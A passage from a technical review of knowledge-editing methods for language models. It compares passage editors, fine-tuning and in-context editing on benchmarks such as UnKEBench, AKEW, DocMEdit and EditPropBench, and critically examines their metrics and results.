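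A model edited with UnKE reproduces the passage almost perfectly but scores only 42.5 on sub-questions about its details. With IKE, the model does better on the sub-questions but reproduces the passage less closely, because a model with the passage in its prompt tends to answer in its own words. Deng and colleagues describe this in-context approach as akin to "cheating" because it leaves the knowledge inside the model unchanged, which is a fair objection if the aim is to change the weights. But IKE's score shows that the passages clearly answer the sub-questions, so poor questions can't explain UnKE's low score.

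Better recitation does not reliably improve answers either. On AKEW's CounterFact passages, adding AnyEdit's chunks to UnKE raised Llama-3's recitation score from 98.4 to almost 100, but lowered its score on sub-questions from 63.2 to 59.0. Editing many passages together also makes recitation depend more on the question's wording. With 64 passages in a batch, the model edited with UnKE still recited nearly perfectly when given the original questions, but its score on paraphrased questions fell from 77.7 to 60.5.

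Zhou and colleagues tested only questions about single facts. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 and compared the question-based editors with AlphaEdit and with ordinary fine-tuning on the passage alone. For AKEW, they tested each fact both as an unfinished sentence and as a question. The scores are ROUGE-L F1, which penalises both missing and extra words.

| Method | Edited with | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, sub-questions |
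|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | question and passage | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | question and passage | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit | triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | passage | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

By this test, AnyEdit and UnKE taught the model almost nothing it could use in a short answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods bind the passage to the exact question used for editing. This is plausible given how AnyEdit works. Suppose it edited the Corven notice into a model with the question "What happened at Corven Robotics?". The model would reach the state that leads to "Tom Berg" after writing the preceding chunk, but a user who asks who runs Corven doesn't supply that chunk.

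The size of the failure is in doubt, however. On the same benchmark and model, Jiang and colleagues report sub-question scores of 37.9 for UnKE and 41.5 for UnKE with AnyEdit's chunks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the original papers' to the use of sub-questions, but Jiang and colleagues used sub-questions too. The form of ROUGE-L does not explain the difference either, because UnKE scores only 24.0 in Zhou and colleagues' tests even on the recall version, which ignores extra words. The format of the prompts might explain the remaining difference. In both sets of results, answering lags far behind reciting, but only Zhou and colleagues' results imply that the editors hardly help.

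The comparison with AlphaEdit is informative because its setup favoured AlphaEdit. Zhou and colleagues turned the test questions into triples rather than running an extractor on the passages, so every edit matched a fact in the test. AlphaEdit still scored below fine-tuning on the raw text, even though the fine-tuned model had to learn everything in the passage. Zhou and colleagues blame conflicts between triples from the same text. Key collision is a likely cause, since most of the facts in one of these passages share a subject.

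### Why later facts are harder to recall

Fine-tuning on the raw passage did best, but the models learned later facts less well than earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted AKEW's questions by where the answer appears in the text and found that scores fell from the first fact to the last, by up to 56.0% on ROUGE-L. The decline appeared with plain fine-tuning, LoRA and a variant of LoRA, on both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and with both kinds of prompt. The same pattern appeared on UnKEBench.

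The proposed cause is context reliance, meaning that the model recalls a fact only when the text that preceded it during editing is present again. Training on a passage teaches the model to predict each token from all the tokens before it. The first fact has little text before it, so a question about it resembles what the model saw in training. A question about the last fact lacks the several sentences that preceded that fact in training.

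One example is a false biography of the biologist Kalevi Kull, which gives his place and date of birth and then says that his birth certificate came from the Florentia City Hall. After fine-tuning on it, Llama-3 could produce the date after the word "Florentia" but not when asked for it directly. It correctly answered a question about his birthplace with "Florentia on May 16, 1952". When asked for the date alone, it began "According to his birth certificate, which was obtained from the Florentia City Hall" and then repeated itself without reaching a date.

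To test the explanation, Zhou and colleagues put the original preceding text back in front of the question, checked that it did not contain the answer, and measured the probability of the right answer. The probability for late facts rose almost to the level of early ones. Some of that rise may occur because earlier sentences can make an answer easier to guess, even for an unedited model. But context reliance predicts this recovery, which means that the edit had stored the late facts in some form.

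Scores still declined along the passage after 10, 20 and 30 training steps, and the extra steps sometimes made answers to questions worse. The decline was steeper in the larger models across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

### What the theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can create context reliance, in a model much simpler than a real transformer. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

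- The model has one layer, and training consists of one gradient step on one example.
- Nearly all the attention goes to two tokens, a relevant one $p$ and a context token $q$. In the Corven notice, $p$ might be "Berg" and $q$ a word from an earlier sentence.
- Before training, $p$ and $q$ each favour a few continuations. The two sets don't overlap, and neither includes the new target.
- The vocabulary is very large, and the learning rate $\eta$ and the strength of the old associations lie within certain limits.

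Let $\delta$ now stand for the attention that $q$ receives as a multiple of what $p$ receives. The layer combines the two tokens into a vector of length one, with weight $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ on $p$ and $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ on $q$. The gradient step links the target to both tokens in proportion to these weights, so $p$ alone gets only part of the credit. The model predicts whichever continuation has the highest score:

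| Continuation | Score with $p$ and $q$ | Score with $p$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| New target | $\eta$ | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |
| Old continuation of $p$ | $1/(1+\delta^2)$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |

If $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the target scores 0.80 and the old continuation 0.50 when both tokens are present. When $q$ is missing, the target scores 0.57 and the old continuation 0.71, so the model returns to its pre-edit output. By the theorem, this happens whenever $\eta$ is between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1.

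The proof has a small gap because it omits a comparison between the target and the old continuations of $q$. If $q$ gets more attention than $p$, these continuations score $\delta/(1+\delta^2)$, which is higher than the score of the old continuations of $p$. Raising the lower limit for $\eta$ to $\delta/(1+\delta^2)$ closes the gap.

The theorem's restriction to one step is a more serious limitation. A second equal step would double the target's score. In the example, the target would then have the higher score, 1.13 to 0.71, even without $q$. Further training therefore removes context reliance in the simple model, but it did not in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues call context reliance "an inherent consequence of gradient-based optimization", but the theorem only shows that one step can produce it, and they acknowledge that the effect of many steps is an open question. The evidence for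 context reliance in real models therefore comes from the experiments.

### Two remedies that failed

Zhou and colleagues tried training on each sentence separately, which should help if earlier text causes the problem. Scores improved slightly for late facts but dropped greatly for early ones, and the overall decline remained. They think splitting breaks the links between sentences. In the Corven notice, for example, "The heads of Corven's divisions will report to him from 1 June" would, on its own, teach the model nothing about Berg. Replacing pronouns with names before splitting might avoid some of the damage.

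The other remedy was to train on several paraphrases of the passage, so that no single wording could become the cue for a fact. This lowered scores at every position and didn't reduce the decline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have introduced errors, or that the model may have come to rely on the meaning of the earlier text, which stays the same in every version.

### Training with less context

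Zhou and colleagues then changed the training objective itself. Their method, COIN, adds two losses to ordinary fine-tuning on the passage:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the context alignment loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\ \Big\|\ P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big)$$

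KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $T$ is the length of the passage in tokens. The model predicts each next token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last $k$ tokens, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two predictions. Here $k$ is 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for others.

The third term, the knowledge consistency loss, protects the model's other knowledge:

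$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}} = \lVert (W-W_0)\,K_0K_0^{\top}\rVert^2$$

$W_0$ and $W$ are the edited matrix before and after training, and $K_0$ holds keys from Wikipedia text, as in AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit blocks changes along the directions that ordinary text uses most, while COIN only penalizes them.

COIN reduced context reliance but did not remove it. ROUGE-L fell by 22.9% between the first and last positions in the passage with COIN, compared with 41.8% with plain fine-tuning. The table shows what each loss contributed on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.

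| Losses added to fine-tuning | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| Consistency only | 51.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Alignment only | 58.6 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Both (COIN) | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

On unfinished sentences, nearly all the improvement comes from the alignment loss. On UnKEBench, the consistency loss alone helps more than the alignment loss alone, although it has nothing to do with context. It mostly seems to reduce superfluous words in the answers. Less reliance on context therefore explains only part of the rise from 36.0 to 44.5.

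The gain on UnKEBench was also much smaller for the version of Llama-3 without instruction tuning, where plain fine-tuning already scored 54.6 and COIN 56.6. On the instruction-tuned version, COIN did improve on plain fine-tuning in the Kull example. The model edited with COIN gave the same reply about his birthplace as the plainly fine-tuned one, but when asked for the date alone, it answered "On 16 May 1952".

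Some facts need more context than others, so a fixed window can also be too short and attach a fact to the wrong cue. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem. In the Corven notice, for example, the five words before "Tom Berg" are "the same day. Her successor". If each word were one token, the alignment loss would train the model to continue them with "Tom Berg", even though those words mention neither Corven nor Ruiz.

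Zhou and colleagues also tried COIN on MQuAKE, whose chained questions depend on edited triples. They counted a question as answered correctly if the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Method | All questions | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 29.2 | 20.3 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 33.8 | 27.1 | 42.0 | 31.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.2 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 34.5 |
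| Fine-tuning | 71.7 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| COIN | 75.9 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 67.8 |

The measure behind these figures is very lenient, so they don't show that the ripple-effect problem is solved. When Zhou and colleagues required fine-tuned Llama-3 to produce the new answer exactly, its score fell from 71.7% to 5.6%. Even an unedited model assigns the new answer the higher probability in 29% of cases, so many of these comparisons are between two improbable answers.

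They attribute fine-tuning's advantage to training on complete statements of the facts instead of just the new objects. A version trained on the objects alone scored almost the same on the lenient measure, at 71.3%, but only 0.4% on exact answers. Training on full statements therefore helped the model give the exact answer, though it still rarely did.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning had looked hopeless in earlier tests on passages. Deng and colleagues gave one version a ROUGE-L score of 7.3 for recitation, far below MEMIT's 41.0. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that poor settings were to blame, much as Yang, Tang and colleagues found for single facts. They varied four choices:

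- whether the loss covers every token of the target or only the final one
- whether training changes one layer or all of them
- whether it changes the feed-forward or the attention blocks
- whether the prompt uses the chat format that the model was trained on

They named the best version FT-UKE and added a proper test of locality, which passage editing had lacked. Deng and colleagues had relied on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but MMLU scores barely differed between methods. Fine-tuning every layer, for example, left Llama-2 with a recitation score below 1 but lowered its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. The unedited model scored 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

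For each passage in UnKEBench and AKEW's CounterFact set, Xiong and colleagues added three locality items. One is built around a Wikipedia text on a related topic that shares no facts with the edit, one around a random Wikipedia text, and one around an unrelated single fact. The score measures how similar the model's outputs are before and after the edit. These are the ROUGE-L results for Llama-3, with one passage edited at a time.

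| Method | UnKEBench: original question | Paraphrase | Locality | AKEW: original question | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 55.7 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

FT-UKE has the best average on both benchmarks, mainly because it scores much higher on paraphrased questions. But on UnKEBench it has the worst locality of these four methods, ten points behind AnyEdit, a trade-off that can't be seen from the average alone. In tests with larger batches of passages, its average lead over the earlier methods grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points.

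The locality scores are low for every method, including MEMIT, which barely learned the passages. A score of 50 means about half the wording of an unrelated answer changed, though the new wording may be just as correct. Scores for similarity in meaning were higher, about 78 to 86 for these methods. Even so, an edit as small as one passage altered how the model wrote about many unrelated things.

Tian and colleagues later confirmed that FT-UKE recites passages well. With Llama-3.1 on EditEverything, it scored 99.9 for word overlap, compared with 75.0 for AnyEdit++ built on MEMIT. That score leaves almost no room for improvement from cutting the text at surprising tokens. Ordinary training with good settings is therefore at least as good as the specialised editors at reproducing a single passage. But Xiong and colleagues' main tests required models to reproduce whole passages, so they don't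 show whether FT-UKE can answer questions about single facts better than the fine-tuning that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### One passage after another

Most of these tests restore the original model before each new passage. A model in use would have to keep earlier updates while it received later ones, and passage editors do this poorly. *ManiEdit* reports that after Qwen2.5 received 500 UnKEBench passages in sequence, it scored 15.9 for recitation with AnyEdit, 13.2 with AnyEdit++ and 21.3 with FT-UKE. The unedited model scored 25.9 in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so the edits made it worse at these questions. AnyEdit also brought the model's accuracy on three standard language tasks close to zero after only 100 edits.

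The ManiEdit method cuts each passage at tokens whose keys are unusual, which it measures with

$$k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}k$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises the keys of ordinary text. The denominator in ROME's formula has the same form. When this value is large, a small change to the matrix is enough to produce the desired output, so the edit disturbs less of what the model already knows. ManiEdit also penalises changes along the directions that ordinary text uses most, and steers each new update away from the keys of earlier edits.

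After the same 500 passages, ManiEdit scored 39.4 for recitation, compared with 31.7 for the best competing method. Accuracy on the three language tasks stayed within about one point of the original model's. ManiEdit therefore largely keeps the model from collapsing, but it retains much less of each passage than a single edit does. AnyEdit scored 94.9 on the same benchmark and model when it stored only one passage.

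## How editing methods score on whole-document updates

Researchers mostly score passage editors on reciting a text or answering questions about it. DocMEdit tests whether a model can revise an article, so Zeng and colleagues compared each output with both the old and newer Wikipedia introductions.

### The scores and a worked example

Let $y$ be the old document, $y'$ the target and $\hat y$ the model's output. $U(a,b)$ is the part of $b$ that is new compared with $a$, and $R(a,b)$ is the part that they share. $E(x)$ is the set of triples that a program extracts from $x$. Two scores measure the whole update:

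$$\text{DR} = \text{ROUGE}\big(U(y,\hat y),\,U(y,y')\big), \qquad \text{DE} = \frac{|\,U(E(y),E(\hat y)) \cap U(E(y),E(y'))\,|}{|\,U(E(y),E(y'))\,|}$$

DR, or Document-ROUGE, is the word overlap between the sentences the model changed and the sentences it should have changed. DE, or Document-Entity, is the share of the target's new triples that the output also contains. Two more scores do the same for each fact $f_i$:

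$$\text{ER}_i = \text{ROUGE}\big(U(y,\hat y),\,f_i\big), \qquad \text{EE}_i = \frac{|\,U(E(y),E(\hat y)) \cap B_i\,|}{|B_i|}, \qquad B_i = E(f_i) \cap U(E(y),E(y'))$$

ER is Edit-ROUGE and EE is Edit-Entity. $B_i$ holds the target's new triples that fact $i$ supports. The last two scores measure locality inside the document:

$$\text{RSE} = \text{ROUGE}\big(R(y,\hat y),\,R(y,y')\big), \qquad \text{ESE} = \frac{|\,R(E(y),E(\hat y)) \cap R(E(y),E(y'))\,|}{|\,R(E(y),E(y'))\,|}$$

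The names ROUGE Side Effect and Entity Side Effect are misleading, because a high score on either metric means the model kept more of what it should have kept.

The entity scores are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a short encyclopedia article about Corven Robotics needs updating because Aldmoor Group now owns the company and Tom Berg now runs it. The table lists the triples in each version of the article.

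| About Corven | Old article | Target | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | warehouse robots | warehouse robots | warehouse robots |
| Founded | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Offices | Leeds | Leeds | Manchester |
| Chief executive | Ana Ruiz | Tom Berg | Tom Berg |
| Owner | – | Aldmoor Group | – |
| Employees | – | – | 4,000 |

The target has two new triples, one about Berg and one about Aldmoor, and the output contains one of them, so DE is 50%. EE is 100% for the fact about Berg and 0% for the fact about Aldmoor. The output keeps two of the three old triples it should keep, so ESE is 67%.

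The invented workforce of 4,000 doesn't lower any of these scores. The move to Manchester lowers ESE only because it replaced Leeds. DE and EE measure recall alone, so a model can raise them by writing more. Logan and colleagues, whose ROUGE measure DocMEdit adopted, also measured entity precision, the share of names in the new text that belong there. In the example, a precision score over triples would be one in three.

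In their own results, a trivial program that pasted all the evidence after the old article reached an entity recall of 64.9%, compared with 54.9% for the best trained system. Its precision was 37.9%, compared with 69.9% for the most precise system. DocMEdit doesn't measure entity precision, so only its ROUGE scores could show that such a program performs poorly.

Zeng and colleagues also had people rate the coherence of 100 outputs per method, giving 0 to a severely incoherent text, 1 to a partly coherent one and 2 to a fully coherent one.

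### One item, five outputs

In the Belle Bay item, the target keeps the old sentence and adds that the formation "is locally overlain by" the Andersons Cove Formation. Zeng and colleagues print what Llama2 wrote under each condition:

| Method | What happened to the old sentence | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | kept | invented geology, with references to surveys in Quebec and Ontario |
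| Fine-tuning | kept, with "Canada" added | membership of the "Taconian Orogeny" and an age of over 800 million years |
| MEMIT | replaced by one about "The Bay Formation", of late Devonian age | a list of places where it is exposed |
| IKE | kept, with "Canada" added | "It is overlain by the Andersons Cove Formation." |
| SKEME | identical to IKE | identical to IKE |

The in-context methods SKEME and IKE both found the right fact. Neither weight edit's output mentioned Andersons Cove, and MEMIT's also left out the formation's name.

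A reader would accept the IKE output as correct, but it scores poorly. If ROUGE counts single words and balances precision against recall (Zeng and colleagues don't name the variant), the output's new sentence alone would get a DR of 89, because it shares eight words with the target's. But "Canada" makes the first sentence count as changed too, and that sentence's 13 words would lower the score to 52. RSE falls to zero because no sentence is left exactly as it was.

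ER has a different problem, because it compares the output with another article's wording of the fact. Under the same assumptions, the target's own new sentence would score only about 38.

EE may be undefined for this item. The fact yields a triple like (Andersons Cove Formation, overlies, Belle Bay Formation), while the target yields one that starts with Belle Bay Formation. If the two triples don't match, $B_i$ is empty and the formula divides by zero.

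### Results on Llama2

Zeng and colleagues tested two weight editors, MEMIT and fine-tuning of a single layer. The in-context methods differ mainly in how they find facts:

- **IKE** turns the document and the stored facts into vectors and fetches the nearest ones.
- **EREN** also searches by vectors, in a growing notebook of facts, and adds an instruction to read the facts and update the document, or to reply that no update is possible. It needs a model trained to follow instructions.
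- **SKEME** looks facts up by entity in a graph, using the article's title as the entity. Several of the same researchers had developed it a year earlier.

The table gives the results for Llama2. All the scores run from 0 to 100 except coherence.

| Method | DR | DE | ER | EE | RSE | ESE | Coherence (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.1 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 1.05 |
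| Fine-tuning | 24.8 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 0.60 |
| MEMIT | 19.6 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 40.5 | 34.9 | 0.62 |
| IKE | 19.8 | 26.3 | 22.8 | 12.2 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 1.03 |
| SKEME | 21.1 | 29.3 | 25.8 | 23.9 | 47.3 | 49.2 | 1.00 |

Even the best method got fewer than a quarter of the supported changes into the article. Editing the model's weights barely worked and made the text much less coherent.

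The methods rank very differently on DR, with the unedited Llama2 first at 26.1. A pure copy of the old article would score zero, so Llama2 must have made up text that happened to share words with the real update. Zeng and colleagues suspect the same and put more weight on the entity scores.

The methods that edit weights were also slower than SKEME. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, took 40.4 (presumably seconds per item) unedited, 40.6 with SKEME, 67.6 with fine-tuning and 72.9 with MEMIT.

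### Results on other models

EE depends most directly on the supplied facts, so it is the most useful score for comparing models. A dash means that Zeng and colleagues did not test the combination.

| Model | No editing | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | IKE | EREN | SKEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.3 | – | 5.5 |
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 | – | 23.8 |
| Llama2 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 12.2 | – | 23.9 |
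| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.3 | – | – | 10.0 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | – | – | 45.5 | 55.9 | 54.5 |

DeepSeek-V3, by far the strongest of these models, scored about 55 with either EREN or SKEME and 27.2 without any facts. It came out in December 2024, a month after the newer Wikipedia snapshot, so its training data may have included some of the updated articles. Retrieval raised its score by 18 to 29 points, depending on the method, but raised its DR score by at most three points (from 34.8 to 37.7). This is more evidence that DR hardly measures whether a model used the facts.

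The three weight-edited models, GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J (2021) and Llama2 (2023), are old, and models like these struggle even to copy an article. Before any editing, Llama2 already lost 45% of the triples it should have kept. These results therefore don't show how weight editing would perform in a model that revises documents competently.

EREN has the highest EE on both models it ran on, which doesn't support the paper's description of its results as unsatisfactory. The paper's explanation is that EREN is built to judge whether a fact is relevant, and every fact in the dataset is relevant. But about half of the facts EREN retrieved were irrelevant to the document, so it did have to judge relevance.

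The paper also reports that every model lost much more of the old document after editing. That is true of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and, for the most part, Llama2. But for Mistral and DeepSeek, nearly every retention score went up:

| | RSE, no editing | RSE, with retrieval | ESE, no editing | ESE, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.4 | 33.6–36.3 | 8.6 | 11.8–25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 59.0–63.8 | 88.8 | 88.6–92.4 |

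The one exception is SKEME on DeepSeek, where ESE fell by a quarter of a point. Mistral's unedited outputs were coherent (1.94 out of 2) but kept almost none of the old triples. Mistral seems to have written something other than an updated article, and the facts in the prompt probably made the task clearer. So supplying facts to a capable model doesn't have to damage the rest of the document.

### Why the entity scores need care

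Fine-tuning had the highest DE in the GPT-J group, at 35.0, but its output was evidently nearly useless. The same model had a DR of 2.4, an EE of 1.0 and a coherence of 0.48, and it kept 1.5% of the triples it should have kept.

A recall-only score makes such a result possible because adding nonsense to the output doesn't lower it. But recall alone doesn't explain how the model recovered a third of the new triples while using almost none of the facts. The scoring code may give credit when the extractor finds no new triples in the target, which would favour outputs from which it can't extract anything either. Other DE scores are also strange. GPT-2 XL with IKE (31.8) scores higher than Llama2 with SKEME (29.3), and unedited GPT-2 XL (24.1) scores higher than unedited DeepSeek (23.6).

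Extraction errors, like the many "had as last meal" triples, also distort the scores. In the item on the village of Ashaghy Gushchular, the update moves the village from Shusha District to Khojaly, but the only new triples in the target list two neighbouring villages, Malibeyli and Yuxari Quscular, as part of Shusha District. A model could score 100% on DE by appending the sentence from which the program took those triples, even if it left Ashaghy Gushchular in the wrong district.

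The EE figures may also rest on little data. Unrounded, the five scores for GPT-2 XL are 2.25, 3.00, 3.00, 9.25 and 5.50, all exact multiples of a quarter. Averages over 37,990 items would almost never fit that pattern, but averages over a few hundred would. Zeng and colleagues state that they used the whole dataset, so perhaps most facts dropped out because their $B_i$ was empty. With 200 items, a score of 24% would have a standard error of about three points. SKEME's lead over the weight editors is much larger than that, but MEMIT's two-point lead over the unedited Llama2 might be due to chance.

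### Was the comparison fair to each method?

MEMIT edits the representation of a subject, and Zeng and colleagues used the article's title as the subject of every fact. They therefore entered the sentence about Andersons Cove as a fact about Belle Bay. This is reasonable because the Belle Bay article has to change, but it can cause key collision when an article has several new facts. Collision can't fully explain MEMIT's low scores, though, because about half the items have only one fact. MEMIT also had to store full sentences, although its inventors designed it for short objects.

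In the DocMEdit tests, fine-tuning changed only one layer. Later work on single facts and passages improved considerably on this kind of set-up, so a well-tuned version would probably score higher.

The in-context methods had a handicap of their own. To keep prompts short, they supplied at most five facts, while the weight editors received all of them. Retrieval quality differed too, in percent:

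| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 47.2 | 89.7 |
| EREN | 47.6 | 89.9 |
| SKEME | 100.0 | 93.0 |

Vector search has lower precision than entity search mostly because it is set to return five facts. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it is worse at finding facts, but the vector search in IKE and EREN ranks them well and has no rule for when to stop returning them. If an article has one relevant fact and the retriever returns five, precision can't exceed 20%. Averaged over the numbers of facts per item in DocMEdit, the highest precision possible for a retriever that always returns five is about 46%. IKE and EREN score slightly above that, so they presumably returned fewer than five for some items.

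The surplus facts seem to have lowered scores. IKE and SKEME found a similar share of the relevant facts, but SKEME's EE was about twice as high on Llama2 and GPT-J. Adding an instruction to the prompt may offset this effect. EREN retrieved as much irrelevant text as IKE, and the published prompts differ only in EREN's extra instruction, but EREN scored about nine points higher than IKE on Mistral and ten points higher on DeepSeek. Other differences in EREN's code could have contributed.

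### Longer documents, more facts and later updates

Zeng and colleagues then looked at what made items difficult, using Llama2 throughout. Length here is the number of characters in the old and new versions together:

- Up to 512, the unedited model already handled some items. IKE and SKEME improved on it, while fine-tuning and MEMIT made it worse.
- From 512 to 2,048, which covers 61% of the dataset, only IKE and SKEME helped.
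- Beyond that, almost every method failed.

All the methods also did worse on longer facts. Fine-tuning had some success with short ones. IKE's scores dropped quickly as facts got longer, and SKEME's dropped more slowly, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to vector search working poorly on long sentences.

More facts per document also lowered every method's score. The in-context methods led when there were few facts but declined faster, and at five or more they fell behind fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that weight editing handles complex updates better, because items in the top group have about 7.5 facts on average, and even a perfect retriever limited to five could supply only two thirds of them. The plotted score is also DE, which ranked a nearly incoherent GPT-J first. But the five-fact limit doesn't explain the decline between one fact and four, so using several facts at once seems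 difficult in itself.

These comparisons vary one factor without holding the others fixed. A long article probably has more new facts than a short one, so the effect of article length is mixed with the effect of the number of new facts.

In a last experiment, the researchers added the changes made to Wikipedia between April 2022 and November 2023. The model now started from the 2022 article, and its facts came from two successive rounds of updates, some of which contradicted each other. SKEME's EE fell from 23.9 to 19.6, IKE's from 12.2 to 10.8 and fine-tuning's from 7.2 to 6.2. MEMIT's barely changed because it was already close to zero. Fine-tuning's other accuracy scores fell further, with ER dropping from 14.7 to 9.8.

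The prompt lists facts without dates, so a model that finds two chief executives for Corven can't tell which came later. That would be a weakness in a store of updates that grows over the years. This experiment can't show how large the weakness is, because the merged items also have an older starting text and more facts. When there are more facts, the limit of five leaves more of them out.

### Long outputs from newer models

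Later work has tested long outputs from newer models, though on different tasks. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited Gemma3, a 2025 model with 12 billion weights, as well as GPT-2 XL and Llama2. They studied which layer to edit. Their method computes two gradients for each layer, one for the old answer and one for the new, and picks the layer where the two have the largest inner product:

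$$G^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

Here $\theta_L$ are the weights of layer $L$, $\ell$ is the model's loss, and $K_i$ and $K_i'$ are the old and new answers to question $Q_i$.

The table shows how closely a revised version of ROME reproduced 135 UnKEBench passages, measured by word overlap with the target passage. The columns compare three ways of choosing which layer to edit: the noise-and-restore experiment that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, an older gradient method called SaLEM, and the new method.

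| Model | Noise and restore | SaLEM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19.4 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 53.1 | 48.4 | 64.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.7 | 41.1 | 25.8 |

The newer and larger Gemma3 did worse than Llama2 however the researchers chose the layer. The choice of layer changed scores by up to 17 points, and the best choice differed between models. The test measures how well models recite passages, so its results don't predict DocMEdit scores, but they provide no evidence that weight editing of long texts gets easier with newer models.

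Gemma3 scored much higher on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where its best layer reached 85% on the edited text. That score was measured with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words as it predicts each new one. The datasets differ, so the comparison with 41 is loose, but the gap is in the direction that Yang and colleagues' realistic tests of single-fact edits suggest.

Neither DocMEdit nor a recitation score measures whether an edited model's passages contradict one another. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* recommends checking for this. It also found that ROME changed much more of the surrounding factual content than fine-tuning did, which short tests had not revealed. Some of those changes may be correct, because a new fact can make old statements false, but the passages still shouldn't contradict one another.

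### Revising a manuscript when the new fact is in the instructions

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), the closest later counterpart to DocMEdit, tests consistency within a single document. It gives a language model a scientific manuscript and an instruction to change one fact, then checks whether the model also corrects the sentences that depend on that fact. In one item, the size of a dataset changes from 215 documents to 80, so the model has to change both the sentence with the number and a later one that calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling". The test involves no weight editing or retrieval, so it measures how well a model revises a document when it has been given the new fact.

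Real manuscripts don't come with a list of which sentences depend on which facts. Kruthof therefore generated 89 artificial ones from known facts and had a language model rewrite them in more natural prose. They yield 122 items with 1,907 dependent sentences. The best system was Claude Opus 4.7, and its success depended on how the sentence expressed the fact:

| How the sentence expresses the fact | Sentences | Correctly updated |
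|---|---|---|
| States the number | 1,239 | 100% |
| Uses the standard label, such as "medium-scale" | 226 | 99.6% |
| Uses one of a few set paraphrases | 168 | 73% |
| Uses a free paraphrase | 274 | 70% |

The main score covers the two hard groups plus 19 sentences that the model should have deleted. Opus 4.7 scored 70.5%, and the weakest of the five systems scored 14.8%. Most of Opus's failures were sentences it left unchanged. Asking Opus to write a plan first lowered its score to 55.5%, and Kruthof could not determine why.

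An average over all kinds of sentence would hide most of this. On a second set that mixes easy and hard cases, a simple find-and-replace program updated 75% of the dependent sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 updated 77%, and GPT-5 mini, the best system on that set, updated 90%.

Scoring began with an automatic rule that searched for the new value or a listed synonym, and it recognised only 30 of the 461 hard cases as correct. A second language model then read the rest and accepted another 295, such as a change from "intermediate coverage" to "narrow coverage". In a small check, its verdicts agreed closely with an independent human rater's. The strict rule had therefore missed about nine in ten correct updates. DocMEdit's triple matching is also strict, so DeepSeek's low scores on it may partly reflect correct updates that the matching missed because of their wording.

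The 70.5% is itself uncertain because it is often debatable whether a description has become false. One manuscript describes an evaluation of four models as having "restricted coverage of the model space". Leaving that phrase unchanged counts as a failure once the number rises to seven, although seven models might still be restricted coverage. Two human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a sentence had changed, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 out of 1. Their agreement on whether it should have changed was −0.04, no better than chance. This statistic can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so the raters may have disagreed less than it suggests.

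## When the expected output does not follow from the edited facts

Kruthof's raters could not agree on which sentences a changed number had made false, even when they could see the new number. Whole-document updates have a related problem because some changes in a revised article do not follow from the facts the editor supplies. A model can get those changes right only by drawing on its old knowledge or by guessing.

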